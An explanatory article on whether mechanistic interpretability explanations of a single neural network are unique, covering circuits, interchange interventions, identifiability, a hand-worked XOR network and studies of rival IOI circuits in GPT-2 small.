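# Non-unique mechanistic explanations of a single neural network

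## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what uniqueness would require

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network and tries to translate them into algorithms that people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field in similar terms and makes the common comparison to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A researcher usually picks one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and reports which parts of the network produce it and what procedure those parts carry out. In 2025 and 2026, several groups asked whether such a report can be the only correct one, or whether many different explanations of the same network would pass the same tests.

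Anyone with a network's weights can compute every number that leads to an output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts. But a list of billions of multiplications does not help a person understand the network, so a mechanistic explanation replaces it with something much shorter, and there may be more than one way to do this.

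### Networks, circuits and interventions

A graph can represent a neural network's calculation, with nodes for intermediate quantities and edges showing which quantity feeds into which. The smallest node is usually a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to get a number called its activation. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and have two larger kinds of component. An attention head moves information between tokens, for example by copying a name forward to the end of the sentence. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a group of neurons that processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, and add their outputs to it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers with 12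 attention heads in each.

A circuit is a subgraph of this computational graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper describes a circuit of 26 attention heads and matches its main groups of heads to the steps of a simple algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. A full mechanistic explanation therefore has a circuit, a high-level algorithm, and a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. A mapping can be as simple as the rule that an activation above 0.5 counts as "true".

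Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its activation and observing the output. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input. If GPT-2 small stops preferring "Mary" to "John" when a head's output is set to zero, that head contributed something. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later components may rely on the usual level of a signal as a constant offset. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the information about who is who.

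An interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that a component holds the value of a particular variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the result at a location L. To test this, one runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but sets L to the activation it has on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

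One such test is not enough, because different hypotheses can predict the same output. In this example, the output is also 12 if L stores y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (4 + 2 + 6). If the second input is changed to (4, 7, 9), the output is 14 if L stores x + y, 17 if it stores y + z, and 15 if it stores x + z. Researchers therefore run many interchange interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of the pairs.

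A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), among others, uses the terms this way. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

A circuit can have some of these properties and lack others, as a toy case from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either of them does. C1 is sufficient but not necessary, because C2 still gives the right answer without it. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, then compare how the two perform. Removing all of C1 leaves the circuit empty, but the network still succeeds through C2, so C1 is incomplete.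 C1 and C2 together pass the test, and they are also minimal, since each node of C1 matters once C2 is gone. In the real model, a search for the most damaging removals found sets of components for which the gap between circuit and network reached 87% of the model's normal margin between the two names. By that measure the published IOI circuit is incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two ways of working and four questions

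*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods into two strategies. The IOI study follows the circuit-first strategy ("where-then-what") of finding a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, then working out what its components compute. The interpretation should be consistent, meaning that running the network and translating the resulting activation gives the same value as translating the earlier activations and running the algorithm on them.

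The algorithm-first strategy ("what-then-where") starts from a hypothesis, such as "add x and y, then add z", and searches the network for places whose activations behave like the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used it on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, a widely used language model, partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. A weaker network showed no such match, so the method can give a negative result. However, it can only assess algorithms that somebody has thought of. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the strategy to the language model Alpaca, using a few candidate algorithms that the researchers proposed by hand.

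Under either strategy a second answer could turn up at two points, which gives the four questions that Méloux and colleagues ask:

- Is the circuit unique, or do several subgraphs reproduce the behaviour?
- Given one circuit, is its interpretation unique?
- Is there only one algorithm whose variables line up with the network's activations under intervention?
- Given one such algorithm, is there only one place in the network where it fits?

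A single circuit can also have two interpretations. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One neuron takes its input from two others, which can be labeled P ("the inputs are not both true") and Q ("neither input is true"). The neuron's activation fits the labels "P or Q" and "P" equally well, because the two labels differ only when Q is true and P is false, and no input produces that combination. The networks were small enough for Méloux and colleagues to enumerate the candidates, and they found multiple answers to all four questions.

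Earlier work mostly assumed uniqueness without arguing for it. Méloux and colleagues know of no circuit paper that states the assumption, but they collected phrases that imply it: "the curve circuit" in a 2021 study of an image model, "discovering the circuit" in the IOI paper, and the claim in a 2023 paper on automated search that the method "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model. The word "the" is weak evidence, and the IOI paper has "a Circuit" in its title. Its completeness test also shows that Wang and colleagues had considered parallel circuits, though they dealt with them by merging them into one. Research practice is better evidence. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers typically build one dataset for a task and treat the circuit they get from it as the mechanism for that task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026)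 likewise describes a unique or near-unique circuit as the prevailing assumption, and tries to refute it. Yet the field's basic commitments don't require uniqueness. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three working assumptions, all of which could hold for a network with many good explanations: activations encode variables ("features"), circuits combine them, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can to some extent understand.

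### Identifiability

Statisticians call this property identifiability. Each setting θ of a statistical model's unknown parameters implies a probability distribution F(θ) for the data. Two settings are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. The model is identifiable if no two different settings are observationally equivalent, so that F(θ) = F(θ′) implies θ = θ′. In *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971), Rothenberg developed the theory for models with finitely many parameters, and Méloux and colleagues cite him as the source of their term.

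In the model y = (a + b)x, pairs of x and y determine the sum a + b but not a or b individually. If the sum is 8, a = 2 and b = 6 fit the data perfectly, and so do a = 5 and b = 3. Collecting more pairs would not help, because both settings give the same y for every x.

Rothenberg's criterion detects the problem using the information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Under weak regularity conditions, a parameter setting is locally identifiable (distinguishable from all nearby settings) exactly when this matrix is nonsingular. Suppose y also contains normally distributed noise with known variance σ². A small change in a then has the same effect as an equal change in b, so all four entries of the matrix equal x²/σ² for each observation. The determinant is zero, so the matrix is singular and a and b are not identifiable.

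Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, discuss a similar example, in which a variable's mean is the difference of two parameters. Their definitions allow a function of the parameters to be identifiable when the parameters are not, as a + b is here. They also note that an extra restriction can restore uniqueness. If b = 3a, for example, then a must be 2 and b must be 6. That restriction has to come from outside the data, which fit equally well without it.

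The statistical definition carries over to mechanistic explanations, with explanations in place of parameters and the evidence the tests permit in place of data. Identifiability then means that only one explanation satisfies the stated criteria, given that evidence. Explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, whose size depends on the evidence. In the addition example, the single intervention with (4, 5, 6) leaves three algorithms in the class, and the one with (4, 7, 9) separates them. The analogy with statistics is limited because an economist cannot look up a and b, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight in the network. The choice of which simplified description of those weights to accept remains undetermined.

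### When two explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share the same goal and the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations with different goals or different kinds of simplification are complementary, and both can be right. For example, a circuit for IOI is compatible with a circuit for subject-verb agreement. An account in terms of attention heads is also compatible with a finer one in terms of neurons, provided that both describe the heads as doing the same thing.

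Two explanations can seem to have the same goal when they don't. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found circuits separately for variants of a single task, such as active and passive sentences, and tested each circuit on the other variant. Both circuits carried over in only 43 of 136 pairs. Two researchers who use different sentences to study what seems to be the same task may therefore describe two different mechanisms, each correctly.

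The part of the definition about location seems too strict. If a network stores x + y in two places, as in the toy case above, it is true to say that the sum is stored in the first place and also true to say that it is stored in the second.

*Correction: the sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The part of the definition about location may be too strict. If a network stores x + y in two places, the statements 'it is here' and 'it is there' are both true."*

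The two statements conflict only if each includes the claim that there is no other place. That claim matters in practice because people want to act on explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because they identify the components one would have to alter to change the behaviour. An engineer who edits one copy of x + y without knowing about the other may see no effect.

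All of this concerns one network with fixed weights. Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism is a different question. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. This hypothesis could be false even if every network had exactly one explanation, because the explanation could differ between networks, and it could be true even if every network had the same large set of explanations.

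### Three possible sources of multiplicity

Researchers may find several explanations of one network because it contains several distinct structures, each able to produce the behaviour. This is genuine degeneracy, and the toy network with C1 and C2 has it by construction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models ran more than one algorithm in tandem for the same task.

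Several explanations may also pass a test because it is too weak to separate them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that answered ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero (zero ablation) cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Many smaller subsets of the 12 achieved at least half of the full effect, and for eight of the ten questions some of these subsets had no neuron in common. These subsets may not be rival mechanisms, however, because the answer hardly changed when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question. The study covers only ten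 questions and one model, but it shows that many candidate explanations can pass a test based on zero ablation and fail one based on a different ablation.

The discovery method may also be noisy. Circuit searches use a limited sample of prompts, and a different sample can produce a different circuit even if the network has only one mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* requires most of a circuit's units to recur across individual examples of a task, since otherwise the combined circuit is too noisy to describe the task. More prompts and repeated runs should reduce disagreement caused by noise, and a stricter intervention can show that a test was too weak. Disagreement caused by genuine degeneracy would remain after both.

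## Counting every explanation in small networks

When a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and test each one to find out whether more than one passes. A search in a large model can overlook candidates, so finding only one explanation is weak evidence that no others exist. The smallest useful case has four hidden neurons, and a reader can check it by hand.

### An XOR network worked by hand

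The network takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

- h1 = ReLU(A + B)
- h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(A − B)
- h4 = ReLU(B − A)
- output = 0.5·h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4

An output above 0.25 counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0.

| A, B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | 0.5·h1 − h2 | 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4 | Output |
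|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If h3 and h4 are set to zero, h1 and h2 output 0.5 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise, which gives the right answer at a cut-off of 0.25. The same holds for h3 and h4 when h1 and h2 are set to zero. So {h1, h2} and {h3, h4} are both sufficient circuits, and they share no neurons.

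The two pairs use different formulas. The first takes half the number of true inputs and subtracts 1 if both are true. The second has one neuron for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A", and adds their outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes XOR in this second way to show that ReLU neurons can act as logic gates.

Four neurons have only 16 subsets, so we can check them all. Six compute XOR when the other neurons are set to zero: the two pairs, three of the four possible triples, and the full set. The triple without h2 fails because it outputs 1 when both inputs are true. Only the two pairs are minimal.

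The count also depends on the cut-off. The complete network outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it would still compute XOR if the cut-off were 0.75. But each pair reaches only 0.5, and the full set would be the only one of the 16 subsets to pass. The same network therefore has six sufficient circuits under one cut-off and only one under the other.

Each pair can also be interpreted in two ways. In the first pair, let h1 above 0.5 mean "A or B" and h2 above 0.5 mean "A and B". The output gate receives these two truth values, OR and AND. On the four possible inputs they are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the gate should return 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both "OR and not AND" and "OR XOR AND" fit. The two gates differ only on (0, 1), which never occurs naturally because A and B cannot both be true when neither is.

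An interchange intervention can create the missing combination. If the pair runs on the base input (1, 1) but h1 is given the value it has on (0, 0), then h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so the output is −1, which counts as 0. "OR and not AND" gives 0 here and XOR gives 1, so the XOR reading is wrong. When h1 is the neuron exchanged, only one of the 16 combinations of base and source gives the two readings different outputs. The XOR reading would therefore score an IIA of 15/16, or about 94%, and a researcher who tested a small sample of combinations could easily miss the failure.

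The second pair has the same ambiguity. Its output gate could be OR or XOR, because "A but not B" and "B but not A" are never true together. Forcing both to be true gives an output of 1, so the gate is OR. Four explanations therefore fit this network on natural inputs (two minimal circuits with two readings each). Interchange interventions inside the isolated pairs reduce them to two.

Both remaining explanations fail when tested on the complete network. If the first pair were the whole mechanism, giving h1 and h2 their values from (0, 0) while the base input is (1, 0) would change the answer to 0. But h3 is still 1, the output is 0.5, and the answer is still 1, so the first pair is not necessary. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, exchanging the pair gives the source's answer in 12, an IIA of 75%. By symmetry, the second pair has the same IIA.

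At least two accounts that cover all four neurons do better, with an IIA of 100%. In the first, the network computes OR and AND and then outputs "OR and not AND". AND is in h2, and OR is in the other three neurons taken together, because 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4 equals 0 when both inputs are false and 1 otherwise. In the second, the network computes XOR twice, once in {h1, h2} and once in {h3, h4}, and outputs 1 if either copy is true. Researchers could set either account's variables to values from any inputs, and the network's output would always match the account's prediction.

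Both accounts get the arithmetic right, but they are incompatible in the sense defined earlier because they attribute different algorithms to the network. They also suggest different edits. Someone who wants the network always to answer 0 can see from the first account that fixing h2 at 1 is enough, while the second suggests switching off both copies, which means changing all four neurons.

### Differences that should not count

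Some pairs of explanations differ only trivially. Relabelling h1 = 0 as "true" changes the label from "A or B" to "neither A nor B", but a matching change in the output gate cancels the difference and leaves the algorithm the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes this point. Any internal variable of a circuit can be re-expressed in another basis if the function attached to it changes to match, and anyone can add a variable that contributes nothing to the output. Both changes produce a new circuit as faithful as the old one, so circuits are never unique unless some further rule excludes such changes.

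Requiring minimality excludes the idle variable, but "minimal" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four of them using a toy network that combines five components by XOR. The strictest requires the circuit to have the fewest components of any faithful circuit. A weaker one requires only that no smaller part of the circuit works by itself, and an even weaker one checks only what happens when components are removed one at a time. This last check can mislead because, if two components always cancel each other, removing one may spoil the output even though removing both does no harm. Yavuz's first minimality check in the study of neuron groups described earlier had this problem because it removed only single neurons. Yavuz later corrected it to test every smaller subset.

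### Méloux and colleagues' enumeration

Méloux and colleagues trained tiny MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, then counted the explanations in them by running four searches, one for each question in the previous section.

Two of the searches follow the circuit-first strategy. The circuit search finds the subgraphs of a network with zero circuit error, meaning that they reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. The interpretation search lists the ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of each of these circuits that keep the mapping consistent. The other two searches follow the algorithm-first strategy and use IIA as the test. One finds which candidate Boolean algorithms fit the network, and the other lists the places in the network where the variables of a single algorithm fit.

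In one network trained on XOR, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. The mapping search found 159 perfect, minimal mappings for the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested on this network.

The worked example helps explain how a small network can have hundreds of interpretations. A gate with two inputs has four entries in its truth table. If one combination of inputs never occurs, its entry can be either 0 or 1, so two gates fit equally well. If two combinations never occur, four gates fit. These choices multiply across the circuit, so nine gates with one free entry each would allow 512 interpretations. Many of the 535.8 interpretations may result from a weak test that leaves entries free in this way, in which case an interchange intervention that forced the missing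 combinations would eliminate some of them.

That explanation does not account for the 159 mappings, because each scored perfectly on the interchange test. They also had to be minimal, so none is another mapping with idle neurons added. The count of 159 is therefore the more informative of the two results, even though it is much smaller.

The count of 85 circuits needs careful interpretation because a circuit can have zero error without being minimal. A perfect circuit can contain a smaller perfect circuit, as four of the six in the worked network do. Relabelling is less of a concern, since Méloux and colleagues describe the explanations they found as incompatible, and renaming alone would not make them so.

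Some of these counts are lower bounds. The 159 mappings belong to two algorithms, and any other algorithm that fits the network would add to the total. The interpretations use only logic gates, so allowing other operations as well, such as arithmetic on the number of true inputs, could only add more. The count of 85 circuits is exact for that network and that definition of a circuit, because the search was exhaustive.

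### How width, training and tasks change the count

A single network could be unusual, so Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches while varying the layer width k from 2 to 5 neurons. The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for minimal mappings. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Some of this growth is expected, because a wider network has more subgraphs to test and more neurons that can be left out without harm. Each added neuron doubles the number of subsets and multiplies the number of subgraphs by even more, since it brings several connections. But the number of minimal mappings grew by a factor of more than 450, when it should have stayed small if a trained network had a single mechanism in a fixed set of neurons, however many spare neurons surrounded it.

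Méloux and colleagues also added noise to training and varied how long training lasted by changing the loss cutoff, the error level at which it stops. Networks still had multiple explanations after either change, although longer training could plausibly have left only one mechanism, and noise could have eliminated fragile duplicates.

The number of tasks had a clearer effect. The counts fell when networks had to learn several Boolean functions at once, up to four, plausibly because neurons needed for one function are no longer spare capacity for another. Multiple explanations still remained, but of the study's results, this one offers the most hope that large models will have fewer, since they have to do many things with the same weights.

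The largest network in the study was trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. It was too large to enumerate completely, so Méloux and colleagues searched only its tail, the last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The full network has at least this many, because each tail circuit becomes a circuit for the full network when the earlier layers are left intact, and any choice within those layers could only add more. Multiplicity therefore doesn't require a toy task with four possible inputs, but the search didn't cover the part of the network that processes the image.

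*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, studied when equivalent circuits appear. It again used small MLPs and Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and training. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in agreement with Méloux and colleagues. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness.

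Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, while the circuits became more redundant. Both can happen because a network with a single route from input to output can still contain many subgraphs that include enough of that route to work. The worked network shows this on a small scale, since {h1, h2, h3} and {h1, h2, h4} both succeed only because they contain {h1, h2}. A large number of valid circuits is therefore poor evidence of a large number of mechanisms. To count the mechanisms, one would have to know how many of the circuits share the same essential parts.

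### Exact counts in recurrent networks

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, scored every subset of units in 30 gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They mainly study how many interventions it takes to certify a claim about a mechanism, but they needed cases where the right answer was known exactly. They trained each network on running parity, where it has to report after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each network had six hidden units and so 64 subsets.

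He and colleagues tested every subset of units with an interchange intervention. The network reads two three-bit prefixes separately, a base and a donor. The researchers copy the donor's values into the subset, keep the base's values in the other units, and let the network read three more bits. The intervention succeeds if the final answer matches the combined parity of the donor and the last three bits. For example, if the base is 100 (odd), the donor is 110 (even) and the last three bits are 100 (odd), the base would lead to an even total and the donor to an odd one, so "odd" counts as success. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of base, donor and final bits, and the researchers calculated each subset's exact success rate over all of them.

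A 90% success rate is a less demanding threshold than it sounds. The base and the donor have the same parity in half of the contexts, so replacing no units already gives the right answer about half the time.

All 30 networks solved the task with 100% accuracy. The smallest subset with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with the same architecture, training procedure and perfect accuracy can therefore have circuits of different sizes. This comparison between networks does not show that any single network has more than one explanation.

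In the same study, He and colleagues took two checkpoints from a single training run and examined networks with weights partway between them. In one of these networks, three different sets of at most three units passed the 90% threshold, with success rates of 94.0%, 93.2% and 90.2%. In another, two sets passed, and in networks nearer to the point where the best set crossed the threshold, only one did. A small shift in the weights changed the number of valid circuits because several sets scored close to the threshold. The threshold was arbitrary, and at 95% none of the three sets would have passed.

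### From exact counts to larger models

If 159 minimal mappings have a perfect IIA, then a perfect IIA does not guarantee a unique mapping, even when combined with minimality. One counterexample, even a tiny one, refutes the general guarantee. The researchers tested everything, so neither a noisy search nor a small sample of inputs can explain the result.

The problem could be more or less common in large models than in these small networks, because the two differ in ways that have opposing effects. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 different Boolean functions, and two unrelated neurons can easily match the same one by accident. Four binary inputs allow 65,536 functions, and text has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, so accidental matches should become rarer. The number of explanations also drops when a network performs several tasks at once, which suggests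 that models with less spare capacity have fewer explanations.

On the other hand, large models have far more components, and the number of explanations rose steeply with width in the small networks. Researchers can also insist on zero error in a small network, but they usually accept a circuit in a language model if it recovers most of the behaviour, so more candidates qualify. Experiments on networks with a few neurons per layer cannot settle which of these effects is stronger.

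Researchers can't enumerate every possible explanation of a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10^43 subsets of heads, even without counting neurons or connections. Better algorithms offer limited help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does not require its circuits to be minimal, citing a 2025 result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. Researchers can instead pick a small group of components and test all of its subsets.

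Yavuz did this in three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 question-model pairs, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) to the final one (Scar). Twelve random neurons never had this effect.

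Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

The difference seems to depend on how confident the model was. Where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, 13 of 15 cases had separate subsets that worked, compared with 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the dividing line was chosen after some of the results had been seen. The pattern is still plausible, since many different small changes can switch an answer that the model only weakly prefers. Some of the apparent multiplicity would then reflect the question and the threshold rather than the number of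 mechanisms in the model.

He and colleagues found more support for uniqueness. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. In each model they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed in which name was repeated. An intervention succeeded if copying the selected heads' outputs at the last token made the model prefer the other prompt's answer. In all six models, the smallest set with a success rate above 90% was unique. It had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others.

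He and colleagues also tested all 10,296 pairs among the 144 heads, so for the five models with two-head sets, uniqueness does not depend on the choice of 14 heads. In GPT-2 small, they confirmed that no single head or pair is enough, but they tested the uniqueness of the three-head set only among the selected 14 heads, not across all 487,344 possible triples. Selecting heads by their individual effects, as Yavuz also did with neurons, can miss components that matter only in combination.

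The three heads are also far fewer than the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues published for the same model. All three belong to a single group in that circuit, which steers later heads away from the repeated name. Exchanging them switches the answer because the rest of the network still runs and performs the other steps. He and colleagues therefore found a unique smallest set of heads for changing the answer, which is a much narrower result than finding a unique circuit for the task.

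## Rival circuits inside language models

Testing every subset of a group of components requires choosing the group first, and a rival circuit may lie outside it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead searches the whole of GPT-2 small for a circuit that performs a task, then searches again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. It finds two circuits that solve IOI perfectly and have very little in common. However, some details of the result count against multiplicity, and the search may construct circuits that the network doesn't use, so the evidence for multiplicity is weaker than it first appears.

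### A search that penalizes overlap

The researchers treat a circuit as a set of edges. They give each attention head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges when counted this way.

The search is for a sheaf, a subgraph that performs the task when every edge outside it carries zero. Most circuit methods use a less strict test, filling the excluded edges with averages or values from another prompt. This can leave a lot of useful information in the network, and the circuits found this way typically fail when those edges are set to zero.

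Each edge e has an adjustable score l_e. The sigmoid function σ converts this score into a number between 0 and 1, which works roughly like the probability of keeping the edge. At each step the search adds random noise to the scores, keeps the edges that come out above 0.5, runs the model with only those edges, and adjusts the scores to reduce a loss. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss has four terms:

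L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

- L_fidelity is large when the selected edges give wrong answers.
- L_sparsity is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges, so it favours small sheaves.
- L_complete is large when the rest of the network can still do the task without the selected edges.
- L_overlap adds up σ(l_e) over the edges of earlier sheaves and divides by the total number of edges.

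The λs set the weight of each term in the loss. The overlap term would be about 0.036 if a second search kept all 1,158 edges of an earlier sheaf, and about 0.003 if it kept only 96. The search can therefore lower its loss by switching to new edges, as long as they still give the right answers.

### Two sheaves for one task

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the search produced a sheaf A with 1,158 edges and a sheaf B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Of the 2,351 edges in at least one sheaf, 96 are in both, an overlap of 4.1%.

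The overlap between A and B is very low but above chance level, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes it as close to what chance would produce. A contains 3.56% of all edges, so a random set of 1,289 edges would share about 46 with it. Together, A and the random set would cover about 2,401 edges, for an overlap of 1.9%. A and B share twice as many edges as that, which is unlikely to be luck because the standard deviation is only six or seven edges. Some excess is natural, since any working circuit has to connect the input to the output.

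The pair also seems to be a favourable case. In a longer series of penalized searches, the first two sheaves shared 213 of 1,654 edges (12.9%). Two unpenalized searches that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%.

A and B differ mainly in how their nodes are connected. A uses 68% of the model's nodes and B uses 73%. About 55% of the model's nodes are in both, so the two circuits are not separate sets of attention heads.

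They also differ from C1 and C2, the toy circuits described earlier, each of which still works after the other is removed. When the researchers removed A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or B stops working when the other 30,000 edges are active. Both possibilities make it hard to accept the paper's view that such sheaves already operate simultaneously in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which become active only after damage.

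The same procedure found pairs of sheaves for eight other tasks. Seven test grammar, such as whether the model prefers "herself" to "himself" after "Margaret is describing", and one requires the right variable name in a Python function's documentation. Accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 100% and overlap from 5.1% to 11.0%, so the low overlap is not limited to IOI.

### Twenty sheaves and a three-edge core

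The researchers then ran the penalized search 20 times for each task. The IOI sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all 20. The paper presents this shrinking share as a sign that the sheaves have no common core.

Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic, since adding another set can only reduce the number of edges that all the sets share and increase the number they cover together. But the sets overlap much more than chance would predict. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice the observed number. The search repeatedly selected edges from the same region of the network even though the loss penalized this.

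The 11 common edges alone, with everything else set to zero, achieved over 90% accuracy on IOI. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf therefore raise accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and most of the variation between sheaves is in those edges.

The researchers tested the subsets of these 11 edges and found a sheaf with only three edges that still reached 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

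Since this sheaf has no edges into the head's query or key, the head must attend to all tokens equally. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as one that lowers the score of the names it attends to. It plausibly lowers the repeated name's score more because that name occurs twice, leaving the other name with the higher score. If so, the sheaf solves IOI by counting names, whereas the published circuit detects the repetition and steers later heads away from the repeated name.

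The paper argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to between 31% and 32%, so the model usually ranked the wrong name higher. The model can therefore do without any one edge, but it depends heavily on having at least two. This is strange for a chain, because removing one edge already breaks it, so the further loss must come from other paths through the same edges.

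With all three edges banned, the search could no longer find an IOI sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, so that the answer was always the first name in one half, as in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", and always the second name in the other.

The researchers conclude that the core looks essential only when IOI is treated as a single task. But a circuit given only one name order can use position alone, without identifying which name occurs twice, so the sheaves that avoid the core may solve an easier problem. For the mixed task, which is what people usually mean by IOI, the results fit a small shared core with many possible surroundings better than a set of unrelated mechanisms.

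### Other search methods

The researchers tried three other common methods on IOI, including ACDC and Edge Pruning, to check whether the inconsistent circuits were due to one particular algorithm. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. They changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. Edge Pruning optimizes scores for the edges, much as the sheaf search does, but fills the excluded edges with values from other prompts or with averages. They ran it with different random seeds and two losses.

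| Search on IOI | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheaf search with overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.6% |
| Sheaf search without penalty | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
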